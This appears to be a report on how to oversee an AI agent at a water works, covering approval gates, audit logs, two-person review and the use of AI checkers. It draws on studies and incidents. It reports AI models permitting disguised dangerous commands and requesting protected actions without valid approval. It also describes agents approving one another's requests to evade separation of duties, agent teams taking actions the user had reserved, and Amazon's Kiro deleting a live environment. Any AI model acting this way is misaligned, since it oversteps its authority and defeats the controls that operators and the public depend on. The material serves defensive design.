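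Refusing a request can also do harm at a waterworks. If nobody answers a request for a higher dose, the dose stays at 0.5 mg/L, even though dirtier water may need more. An expired request should therefore trigger an alarm, and the works should decide beforehand how long it can safely keep the old dose.

### Logs that lose entries

An auditor can check only what reaches the log. When Jing tested the system one action at a time, the log contained every decision and result. But 9.66 per cent of entries were lost when two programs wrote at once, and 31.32 per cent when eight did. The programs were overwriting or damaging each other's entries, with no attacker involved.

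Making the programs take turns and forcing each entry onto the disk eliminated the loss in the repeated tests. Each write then took about 4.5 times as long, which would not matter for a chlorine dose but could matter in a faster process. The system also skipped damaged entries without warning when it read the log, so it needed a separate check to count them.

These failures are easy to miss because a lost entry looks the same as an action that never happened. A common protection is to include the previous entry's digest in each new entry. If someone later deletes or changes an entry, the digests no longer match, but this check cannot reveal an action that never reached the log.

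The water works can detect actions missing from the log by comparing it with a physical measurement, much as Clark and Wilson's auditors compare the books with the outside world. If the works treats 10 million litres a day at 0.5 mg/L, it should use 5 kg of chlorine a day. If the log shows no dose changes but the stock has fallen by 6 kg in a day, the average dose was 0.6 mg/L or some chlorine went elsewhere. Someone who cannot edit the log should weigh the stock.

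### What the role split achieved in tests

Jing tested the whole design with 313 cases:

- 54 were legitimate tasks.
- 74 were openly dangerous operations.
- 122 were dangerous operations disguised to get past the checks.
- 31 involved tampering with an approved action or misusing an approval.
- 32 broke part of the system on purpose.

Eight versions of the system were tested on these cases, from direct execution with no checks to the full design inside a *sandbox*. In a sandbox, the operating system restricts what a program can change, regardless of what the gate has approved. The table shows the four versions most useful for comparison. The attack figures cover the 117 disguised operations that could have run.

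| Version | Disguised attacks permitted | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple gate that checks the text of each command | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full role design | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full role design and sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The simple gate stopped 64 attacks that had succeeded under direct execution, and the full role design stopped another 15. The sandbox stopped 27 more, three-quarters of those that the full role design had let through. The improvement from the simple gate to the full design is harder to interpret because several features changed at once.

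The benefit of the extra roles is clearer in the tampering tests, where the sandbox made no difference. Checks on the approval and the executor mainly protect against tampering after a decision, whereas the disguised attacks tested whether the system could recognise a dangerous command.

The sandbox also caused all the mistaken refusals. Six of the 54 tasks passed the gate and then failed because the gate allowed actions in some places where the sandbox did not. At the water works, the same thing would happen if the gate allowed a wider range of doses than the controller.

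Jing's rates count operations the system permitted, not harm that occurred. They also count a request for human approval as permission, as if the agent could approve its own request. The true rates would be lower if human approvers refused dangerous requests. On this measure, the full design with the sandbox still permitted 23.0 per cent of openly dangerous operations.

The 7.7 per cent figure comes from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran commands through the real sandbox, five of the 66 that could be judged had an effect, or 7.6 per cent. The similar rates give only limited support to the model, because it had not predicted success for any of those five commands. However, a direct comparison supports the sandbox's importance. Of 88 commands run both with and without it, 45 succeeded only without it, and none succeeded only with it.

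### Telling a model to ask first

Telling an AI model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous is much simpler than separating duties, but three models given this instruction still permitted most dangerous operations. Jing tested Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, asking each to decide on 150 cases five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1 per cent of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7 per cent of the disguised ones.

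These figures overstate how often the models disobeyed, because the scoring again counts a request for approval as permitting the operation, even though the models were instructed to ask. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, so it scored 100 per cent on dangerous operations, although it asked for approval in about a third of all its calls, including those for legitimate tasks. The 78.1 per cent is therefore an upper limit on how often the models would have gone ahead without asking.

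The models were also inconsistent. Even at the setting that should make answers vary least, they gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A fixed gate gives the same answer to the same proposal under the same rules. That makes its mistakes easier to find and fix, though it will repeat them until they are corrected.

### How far to trust the results

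The evidence comes from a single-author preprint that has not yet passed peer review. Jing designed the system, wrote the tests and ran them on one Windows computer. Although Jing finalised the cases before evaluating any version, another tester might think of different attacks. The three language models faced only a sample of the cases, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the full design. The tests involved commands on a computer, not machinery, and excluded agents that work together to defeat the controls.

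The study reports that testing revealed four programming faults that Jing's design review had missed. One fault made part of the system refuse everything, so it looked safer when it was broken. The water works should therefore test its gate by attempting forbidden changes on a spare pump and controller, as well as inspecting the rules.

An independent experiment supports separating approval from execution. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave AI models tasks such as paying an expense claim, where the payment tool required signed approval. When the proof of approval was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick still requested the protected action in 52.1 and 54.2 per cent of trials, respectively. The tool rejects every invalid proof, so it carried out none of these requests. The more informative finding is how often the models requested actions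 they had no right to take.

Zhu and colleagues also show that if an authorised signer approves a false claim, the signature is valid and such a gate lets the action go ahead. At the water works, the gate can confirm who signed a report on a chlorine batch and whether the report is recent, but it cannot measure the chlorine.

### When agents approve one another

The four roles protect the water works only if the agent cannot fill more than one of them, directly or through others. Giving each role to a separate AI agent, with its own name and account, does not guarantee this separation of duties. The security company Kovrr points out that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

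Suppose a quality agent at the works must approve unusual doses. The chlorine agent tells it, "The operators have agreed to 1.2 mg/L. Please confirm." The quality agent has no other information, so it confirms. The log now contains a proposal from one agent and an approval from another, but nobody has made an independent decision.

Several features of agent systems make this likely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a receiving agent may assume someone has already authorised the request. An agent that lacks a permission may also create another agent that has it and delegate the task to it. *L3M* forbids agents from granting permissions to themselves but lets them grant permissions to agents they have created. This rule is useful only if the new agent cannot receive more power than its creator.

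Messages that appear to come from an authority can make the problem worse. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues told models that a claim came from an authenticated source with delegated authority. Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron then chose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claim was false. The increase was similar when the claim was true, so the label made the models more willing to act but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

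Zhu and colleagues offer a simple measure of how much protection an approval rule provides. For an action *x*, let each *Q* be a group of signers whose joint approval is enough:

κ(*x*) = the number of signers in the smallest such *Q*

If one signature is enough, κ is 1. If any two of three signers must agree, κ is 2, so an attacker must control at least two of them to approve a false claim. This is true only if each signer controls their own credentials and honest signers do not approve unsupported claims.

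Suppose the water works requires approval from any two of the chlorine agent, the quality agent and the shift supervisor, so κ is nominally 2. If both agents use the same account, or the chlorine agent can start the quality agent and write its instructions, one compromised agent can supply both approvals, and the effective κ is 1. Adding a third agent under the same control would not help, just as a third identical analyser adds little protection against a shared fault. Even agents with separate accounts may make the same mistakes if they use the same AI model.

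Agents can also lose track of a limit without any attack. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 600 ordinary office tasks. In each task, the user asked for work but reserved certain actions. For example, a user might ask for a draft letter but not give permission to send it. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1 per cent of tasks. In teams where supervisor agents passed work down to others, the rate rose from 2.7 per cent with one level of supervision to 19.8 per cent with three.

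The deeper teams also had more agents and more handovers, so the experiment cannot show how much of the increase came from depth alone. Networks of equal agents took reserved actions less often, in under 1 per cent of tasks, but completed 86.1 per cent of tasks, against 97.1 per cent for the supervised teams. These were office tasks with simulated tools, and the rates would probably differ in a plant.

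Xu and colleagues also compared two remedies. Checking every action against the user's original request reduced unauthorised actions for all six combinations of models and lowered the completion rate by only 1.6 percentage points overall. Passing a shrinking set of permissions from agent to agent worked less well, because it often blocked necessary work and lowered the completion rate by up to 36.3 points. A chlorine agent that runs all day has no single original request, so the gate would have to check each action against the written dosing rules.

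The gate must also check where each request came from. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) requires each request to rely on one specific chain of delegation, so an agent cannot combine permissions from unrelated chains. The water works could use a record of these chains to reject any approval from an agent that the proposing agent had created or instructed. This check is harder when agents from several companies work together, and *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) describes keeping authorisation and audit records consistent across agents as an unsolved problem.

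The water works can avoid much of the difficulty by never treating an agent's message as approval. Its gate would allow routine doses under fixed rules and send unusual ones to the operators, who would have to approve them through their own logins.

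## Human approval and two-person authorisation

When the AI agent at the water works proposes a dose of 1.2 mg/L, the gate holds the order until two operators agree. How much safety this adds depends on what the operators do before they agree. They may well catch a mistake if each works out a suitable dose from the water readings, but they probably won't if they only read the agent's request on the same screen and click "approve".

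### Turning a key and judging a case

The two officers who turn their keys in a US missile launch centre confirm that the launch order is authentic, but do not decide whether the attack is wise. The second officer stops a colleague from launching without an order, but does not protect against a mistaken order. In weapons maintenance, by contrast, the second person has to judge the first person's work.

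Both versions need enough staff. Bunn (2004) points out in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a small guard force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, while the forces that guard Russia's nuclear weapons use a three-person rule. A waterworks with one operator on the night shift would have to call in a second person or delay unusual doses until morning.

Banks use two-person authorisation for payments. One employee enters the payee and the amount, and another releases the money, often with a further approval for large sums. If the second employee only compares the screen with the first one's form, the check catches typing errors but not a forged invoice. To catch a forgery, the second employee has to use information the first did not supply, for instance by ringing the supplier on a known number.

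A second person who only turns a key mainly protects against any one person who is dishonest or whose login has been stolen, while a second person who judges the case also protects against honest mistakes. Rules that only set the number of people, such as the EU AI Act's requirement that two people confirm certain biometric identifications, cannot guarantee protection against mistakes. The water works needs that protection because its most likely danger is a proposal made in good faith that is wrong.

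### Production changes at Google

Software companies call the live systems that serve their customers "production", and a single mistyped command there can cause an outage. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), describe how a second person can approve risky changes. Together with the other controls in the chapter, the process runs roughly like this:

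1. An engineer requests an action and attaches a reason that software can check, such as the number of an open fault report.
2. The authorisation system looks up whether this action needs a second person.
3. A colleague reads the request and approves or refuses it.
4. The system carries out the action and keeps a permanent record of the request and the review.

The colleague can approve something broad, such as temporary membership of a group with access to production, or something narrow, such as one change to one file. Barrett and colleagues prefer narrow approvals where possible, because the approver knows much better what will happen. A narrow approval is also the only kind that software can bind to one exact action.

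Google warns that social pressure can distort an approver's decision. An engineer may not feel able to refuse a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing at their desk. Google suggests letting the approver refer the case to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit some or all approvals of that type. An organisation should make sure that approvers can refuse requests before it builds an approval system.

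The approvers' computers are another weakness. If everyone in a company uses the same centrally managed workstations, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into several and supply both approvals. Barrett and colleagues therefore describe having the person who made the request also confirm it on a separate, more tightly secured phone. This protects against compromised workstations but not against a dishonest employee. A second person's approval protects against the dishonest employee, so the two checks work best together. At the water works, two operators who approve doses from the same control-room computer are open to this attack, even if each has a separate login.

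Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a related control for new code and settings. The control is meant to stop any employee acting alone from affecting user data without authorisation and a stated reason, whether that employee is malicious, has a compromised account or received access by accident.

Sometimes the approval system itself breaks, perhaps because a faulty update makes it refuse everyone. Google keeps an emergency override for this, called *breakglass* after the fire alarms behind glass panels, which bypasses authorisation completely. Barrett and colleagues recommend these limits:

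- Only the team responsible for keeping the service running should have the override.
- For some systems, it should work only from designated rooms with extra physical security.
- Someone should monitor every use closely.
- The team should test it regularly, so that it works when they need it.

Teams at Google can review the past week's overrides at their regular meeting. Colleagues know the work, so they are well placed to notice when someone keeps using the override to reach a system they don't seem to need. When people often use the override for the same legitimate task, the normal tools usually lack something, and the remedy is to build a safer tool.

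The water works needs an override too, since dirty water can arrive while the gate is out of order. An operator could use it to set the dose by hand, but the interlock should stay active. The agent should have no login that can start the override.

### What a second checker is worth

If the first operator accepts one bad dose in ten and the second accepts one in a hundred, multiplying these rates gives one bad dose in a thousand accepted by both. That figure is too low if the second operator's judgement depends on the first's.

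The nuclear industry has a long-established method for estimating such dependence, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) gives THERP's formulas for five levels of dependence. Let *N* be the chance that a checker misses an error when the first person's work has no influence on the check. The table gives the chance, at each level, that the checker misses an error the first person has made, with *N* = 0.01.

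| Dependence | Formula for the miss rate | Result if *N* = 0.01 | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.01 | 100 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.06 | 17 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.15 | 7 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At moderate dependence, the two operators would together accept about one bad dose in 66 instead of one in a thousand. The second operator reduces the risk by a factor of seven, which is less than the factor of ten that engineers may claim for a single function of an ordinary control system.

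The middle three formulas are easier to understand in another form:

miss rate = *N* + *d*(1 − *N*)

Here *d* is 1/20, 1/7 or 1/2. One interpretation is that the checker goes along with the first person in a fraction *d* of cases and judges independently in the rest. The formula shares an awkward property with the beta-factor model for analysers, in that a better checker barely helps. If training cut *N* from 0.01 to 0.001, the miss rate at moderate dependence would fall only from 0.151 to 0.144. Changing how the two people work together would reduce it far more.

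At the water works, the second operator could look at the raw readings and write down a suitable dose before seeing the agent's figure or the first operator's decision. If the two operators also worked in different rooms and answered to different managers, they would have less reason to defer to each other. These steps take time, and they do not help if both operators rely on the same faulty analyser.

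The numbers in THERP deserve some caution because an analyst chooses the level of dependence by judgement, and choosing high rather than low dependence changes the answer by a factor of more than eight. Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* proposes revising the equations with evidence from experiments.

Herberger and Boring also object that the formulas can break the laws of probability. Suppose one event happens 70 per cent of the time and another only 4 per cent. Even if the second event happened only when the first did, its probability given the first would be only 0.04 / 0.7, or about 0.057. THERP's formula for complete dependence sets it at 1. If *N* is the miss rate for an uninfluenced check, and not an average over all cases, the objection matters less for a checker, who can miss an error only when there is one.

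Their other criticism is that THERP has no *negative dependence*, in which one failure makes the next less likely. An operator who has just failed to start one pump may take more care with the second. An approver who caught a bad dose this morning may examine the next few proposals more closely. This effect would make a second check worth more than the formulas imply, although it probably fades once the proposals are correct again.

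### Shirking and false confidence

People can also do worse because they know that somebody else is checking. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), when experts were urging the United States to hire more guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Guards, unlike spare machine parts, know about each other, so each may relax in the belief that the other will make up for it. Sagan calls this *social shirking*.

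Bunn's reply shows that the benefit of adding guards depends on how much each one reduces the others' effectiveness. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn thinks it more plausible that each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by a fixed fraction, such as 0.85 or 0.95. The table shows the effectiveness of the whole force in each case, assuming that it fails only if every guard fails.

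| Guards | Each newcomer subtracts 15 points | Each newcomer multiplies by 0.85 | Each newcomer multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

All three versions support adding a second guard. They differ on the third and later ones, and Bunn notes there was no public data to settle the matter. This is a reason not to ask a third and fourth operator at the water works to approve the same dose, but hardly a reason not to ask a second.

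Adding people can also make each of them braver. Bunn reports that guards at some US plants expected to run away from a serious attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and suggests that a larger force would be more willing to fight. Similarly, two operators might find it easier than one to refuse a dose that a manager wants.

Sagan's other worry is that safeguards encourage people to take more risk. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his account, in which four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer first supported delaying the launch. They changed their minds after a space agency official reminded them that a second O-ring would seal the joint if the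 first did not, but the cold had weakened both rings.

Explanations of the launch decision differ. The official inquiry stressed pressure to keep to the schedule, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers were following rules that had gradually made dangerous conditions seem normal. Sagan argued that the second seal made the launch seem safe enough. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses (shirking, risk-taking and a shared failure that disables everyone at once). A simulation built on those hypotheses can show that they are consistent, but not how strong the effects are in real organisations.

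Managers have many opportunities to make the same mistake with an AI agent. They might install a less thoroughly tested model, or let it propose a wider range of doses, because two operators must approve anything unusual. The operators, meanwhile, may assume that the managers would not have installed an unreliable model.

### When the first party is an AI

An operator who approves an agent's proposal is checking a machine that has usually been right. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, which makes the operator's judgement depend on the agent's.

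In experiments from around 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to mention an event, people using it were more likely to miss the event than people who had no aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. Two-person crews were as likely to make these errors as people working alone. Those aids gave simple prompts, but an AI agent can also write a persuasive explanation for a wrong dose, so the experiments may understate the problem.

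One vendor reported that users approved 93 per cent of its coding agent's permission prompts, but that rate alone is not enough to judge whether they were careless. If one proposal in a hundred is bad, a perfect approver accepts 99 per cent of all proposals, while an approver who never reads them accepts 100 per cent. The relevant measure for safety is the share of bad proposals that people accept.

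Ordinary operation at the water works will hardly ever reveal that share. Suppose the agent makes 60 proposals an hour and, as in the earlier example, orders a harmful dose once in ten years. The operators would see about 5.3 million proposals for each harmful one. Few people could stay alert for an error they may never see in their careers, and their managers could not tell from the log whether they had stayed alert.

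Bunn suggested using mock attacks to collect the missing data on guards. The works can similarly plant false proposals among the real ones and count how many the operators catch, with the executor set to discard the false ones even if an operator approves them. If operators catch 20 planted proposals out of 20, managers can be 95 per cent confident only that the miss rate is below about 14 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would require operators to catch about 300 in a row. The planted proposals also need to resemble mistakes the agent might make, because any operator would notice an order for 600 mg/L.

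### Sixty proposals an hour

Even a conscientious approver can check only a limited number of proposals properly. If a proper check takes four minutes, one person can check 15 proposals an hour. An agent that makes 60 an hour would need four people doing nothing else, or eight if every proposal needs two approvers. A lone approver who tried to keep up would have one minute for each proposal.

The approver could instead check 15 proposals an hour properly and approve the other 45 without checking them. If nothing distinguishes the bad proposals, three-quarters of them would be approved unchecked. With a miss rate of 0.01 for the proposals the approver does check, the overall miss rate is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.01, or about 0.75. If the approver checks every proposal properly before deciding, the backlog grows by 45 an hour and reaches 360 by the end of an eight-hour shift.

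Fifteen an hour is itself too many, because proposals do not arrive at neat four-minute intervals. If they come at random times, queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

average wait = 4 minutes × *b* / (2(1 − *b*))

Here *b* is the fraction of the hour that the approver spends checking. At 10 proposals an hour, *b* is two-thirds and the average wait is 4 minutes. At 14 an hour, the average wait is 28 minutes. By then the water may have changed so much that the proposed dose no longer suits it. Approvals that expire quickly would prevent the pump from using an old dose, but the agent would have to ask again, which would lengthen the queue.

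Adding a second approver does not shorten the queue if both must check every proposal. The pair can still handle only 15 proposals an hour, and each proposal waits for whichever approver is slower.

### Fewer and better approvals

The works can reduce this load in four main ways.

| Remedy | At the water works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by consequence | The gate allows routine doses and sends only unusual ones to the operators | A wrong dose falls within the routine range |
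| Batching | Operators approve a dosing plan for the next 15 minutes | A bad step is hard to see among good ones |
| A limit on the agent's rate | The agent may make no more than 10 proposals an hour | The agent reacts too slowly when the water changes |
| Delay for irreversible acts | An order to delete dosing records waits a day | Nobody looks at it during the delay |

Approval by consequence usually saves the most work. If the gate handles 54 of the 60 proposals by fixed rules, each operator checks the other six, which takes 24 minutes of the hour, and the average wait is just over a minute. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that an organisation class each kind of access by the harm it could do and reserve the strictest controls for the most dangerous. In their example, reading public company information is low risk, while the ability to bypass normal controls is high risk even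 on systems that hold only public information.

Small steps can still add up to a large change. Fifteen increases of 0.05 mg/L would raise the dose from 0.5 to 1.25 mg/L, so the gate should also count the total change over the past hour.

Batching also helps against this danger in one respect, because an operator who sees all fifteen steps as one curve will notice where they lead. If the operator can judge each 15-minute plan in four minutes, reviewing an hour of plans takes 16 minutes. But the operator is approving doses before the readings that should determine them have arrived. Because this approval is broad, it is safer for the plan to set a ceiling on the dose than to give the agent freedom within the period.

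When Google's automated software sends new settings to many servers, a separate program can limit the rate by issuing a permit for each server. Barrett and colleagues stress that engineers should build this limiter independently, so that a bug in the automation is unlikely to affect it too. At the water works, the gate rather than the agent should count the proposals, because an agent that has gone wrong may also miscount.

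A delay gives people time to notice a bad order before it takes effect. It should be used in addition to approval, since a delay alone would let an order go ahead whenever nobody objected. Google gets some of the same benefit by sending new settings to a few servers first and checking that those servers still work before continuing. Delays suit actions that are hard to undo and rarely urgent, but not changes to chlorine doses, which may be needed within minutes.

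Barrett and colleagues draw on long experience to explain these practices but give no error rates with and without them, so the comparison rests mostly on arithmetic and reasoning. On that basis, the water works should adopt approval by consequence first. It spares reviewers the many routine proposals, which people are worst at checking, and leaves them time to examine the unusual ones. The interlock still has to stop any harmful dose that the gate misclassifies as routine.

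### Amazon's second reviewer

An outage in December 2025 of Cost Explorer, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that shows customers their spending, led Amazon to require a second person's review. The Financial Times, as cited in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to the newspaper, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that was normally required.

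Amazon disputes much of this. It attributes the outage to user error in configuring a role's permissions, and says the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. It describes the event as brief and extremely limited, affecting one service in one region, and says no customers asked about it. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

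The two accounts differ on how much to blame the AI, but in both the permissions were too broad. With a narrower role, neither the engineer nor the agent could have deleted the environment. According to AWS, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but users can configure which actions it may take. This first approval is weak protection for a live system if one engineer can switch it off.

Afterwards, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", among other safeguards. Whether this would have prevented the outage depends on what the peer reviews. A colleague who saw an order to delete a live environment would probably have questioned it, but one who only had to confirm that the engineer needed access to production might well have agreed, and the agent could then have deleted the environment. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify in its reply who counts as a peer or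 whether the rule covers access for an agent.

A dispute over Amazon's shopping website in March 2026 is less clear evidence of a second-person rule. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. The Financial Times reported that an internal document originally listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. CNBC reported that a senior executive planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

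Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. It denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. In a statement reported in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, it also denies that junior and mid-level engineers now need senior approval for every AI-assisted change.

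In the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, a person was already making the decision: an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki page. A second engineer who checked the same page, or asked the same tool, could easily have approved the same mistake. To catch it, the reviewer would have needed a different source, such as the live system's current settings or a trial on a small part of that system.

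## Using a second AI model as an independent check

Having two operators approve every unusual dose takes a lot of staff time, so managers at the water works may want to replace one of them with a second AI model that accepts or refuses each dose the agent proposes. They need to know what share of the agent's wrong doses this checker accepts. Even a checker that is right 99 per cent of the time overall adds almost nothing if its mistakes fall on the same cases as the agent's.

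### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write their own version of a program, a computer runs all the versions, and a voting component selects the majority answer. The method assumes that separate teams will make unrelated mistakes.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that independently written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a trusted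 28th program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99 per cent of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed at once in two of those. Based on the published test statistic, independent failures would have produced only about 126 cases in which two or more programs failed together.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounding. Others forgot that three points can also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 of those cases. Programs from different universities shared faults, so having different teachers and classmates had not prevented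 them.

The experiment used one fairly small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless.

### Why separate work fails on the same cases

Eckhardt and Lee's model explains how programs can fail together even when nobody has copied anything. Some cases are harder than others, and a hard case is hard for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a separately written program fails on a particular case. Across all cases:

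chance that one program fails = average of θ

chance that two programs both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. If every case were equally hard, the variance would be zero and the independence calculation would be right.

Suppose 95 per cent of situations at the water works are routine, and the agent and the checker each have a 0.001 probability of getting a routine one wrong. The other 5 per cent are hard, perhaps because a storm has muddied the river, and each model has a 0.2 probability of getting a hard one wrong.

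| Situation | Share of cases | One model fails | Both models fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Hard | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| All cases | 1 | 0.011 | 0.0020 |

If the agent and checker erred independently, their joint failure rate would be 0.011², or 0.00012. The true rate is about 17 times higher. When the agent errs, the checker also errs about 18 per cent of the time, so it reduces the risk by a factor of about 5.5 instead of 91. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a shared cause behind roughly a sixth of the failures, although the agent and checker share no equipment.

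Improving both models on routine cases would not help, because nearly all joint failures happen on hard cases. Tests in calm weather would also be misleading, since each model would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

In the formula, the two models are separate draws from a varied population. Two copies of one model that always give the same answer to the same input are a single draw, so their joint failure rate would be the full 0.011 and the checker would add nothing.

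Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods, A and B, which may find different cases hard:

chance that both fail = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive when the two methods tend to fail on the same cases and negative when they tend to fail on different ones. When it is negative, both methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If the checker were prone to fail in a different 5 per cent of situations from the agent, the joint failure rate would fall from 0.0020 to about 0.00002, even though neither model had become more accurate. Designers therefore gain more from a checker that tends to fail in different situations from the agent than from one that a separate team has built in much the same way.

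### AI-written programs repeat the result

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Each of 23 models attempted the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. In the million cases that followed, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

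Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. In 158 of the pairs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least one case. In 87 of those pairs, they failed exactly the same cases.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, mainly because the other programs outvoted the few very bad ones. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 times for the worst group. At the 95th percentile, however, failures fell only from 429 to 419, because voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

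*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs from 12 models on 224 contest-style problems. Voting among three programs from one model achieved 27 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among programs from different models achieved 44 per cent. Rewording the instructions made little difference. The most reliable pairing of models was right 97 per cent of the time, no better than its stronger member alone, which was right 98 per cent of the time.

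Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. This is a problem for a plant, because people most need a second opinion when conditions are extreme.

### How often language models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement in a specialised field, where models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

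These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. A checker that works out its own dose and compares it with the agent's can catch two wrong doses only if they differ. If the right dose is 0.6 mg/L and both models choose 0.9, the comparison raises no alarm, but it does if one chooses 0.9 and the other 0.4.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, directly measured how often models err together. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better, using 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always together. The models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

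A standard formula converts this correlation, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

The three models therefore provide about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. For two judges with the same error rate *q*, the correlation also gives the chance that the second errs when the first has erred:

*q* + ρ(1 − *q*) = 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60

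This has the same form as the dependence formula for human checkers, and it puts the models slightly above that method's "high" level. A checker that missed 60 per cent of the agent's errors would reduce risk by a factor of only 1.7. Checking a chlorine dose is different from judging two pieces of text, and a tenfold overdose should be far easier to spot. Still, without evidence from the task itself, engineers should not credit an AI checker with the maximum risk reduction factor of ten allowed for an ordinary control function.

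Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on 17 of them (5.2 per cent), about 2.5 times the rate predicted from pairwise correlations. Adding more models may therefore never resolve some cases, although the study is a single-author company preprint and 17 problems are a small sample.

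Two people's errors may be more independent than two models' errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research, not from a test on the same questions, so the gap is approximate.

### Judges that favour similar models

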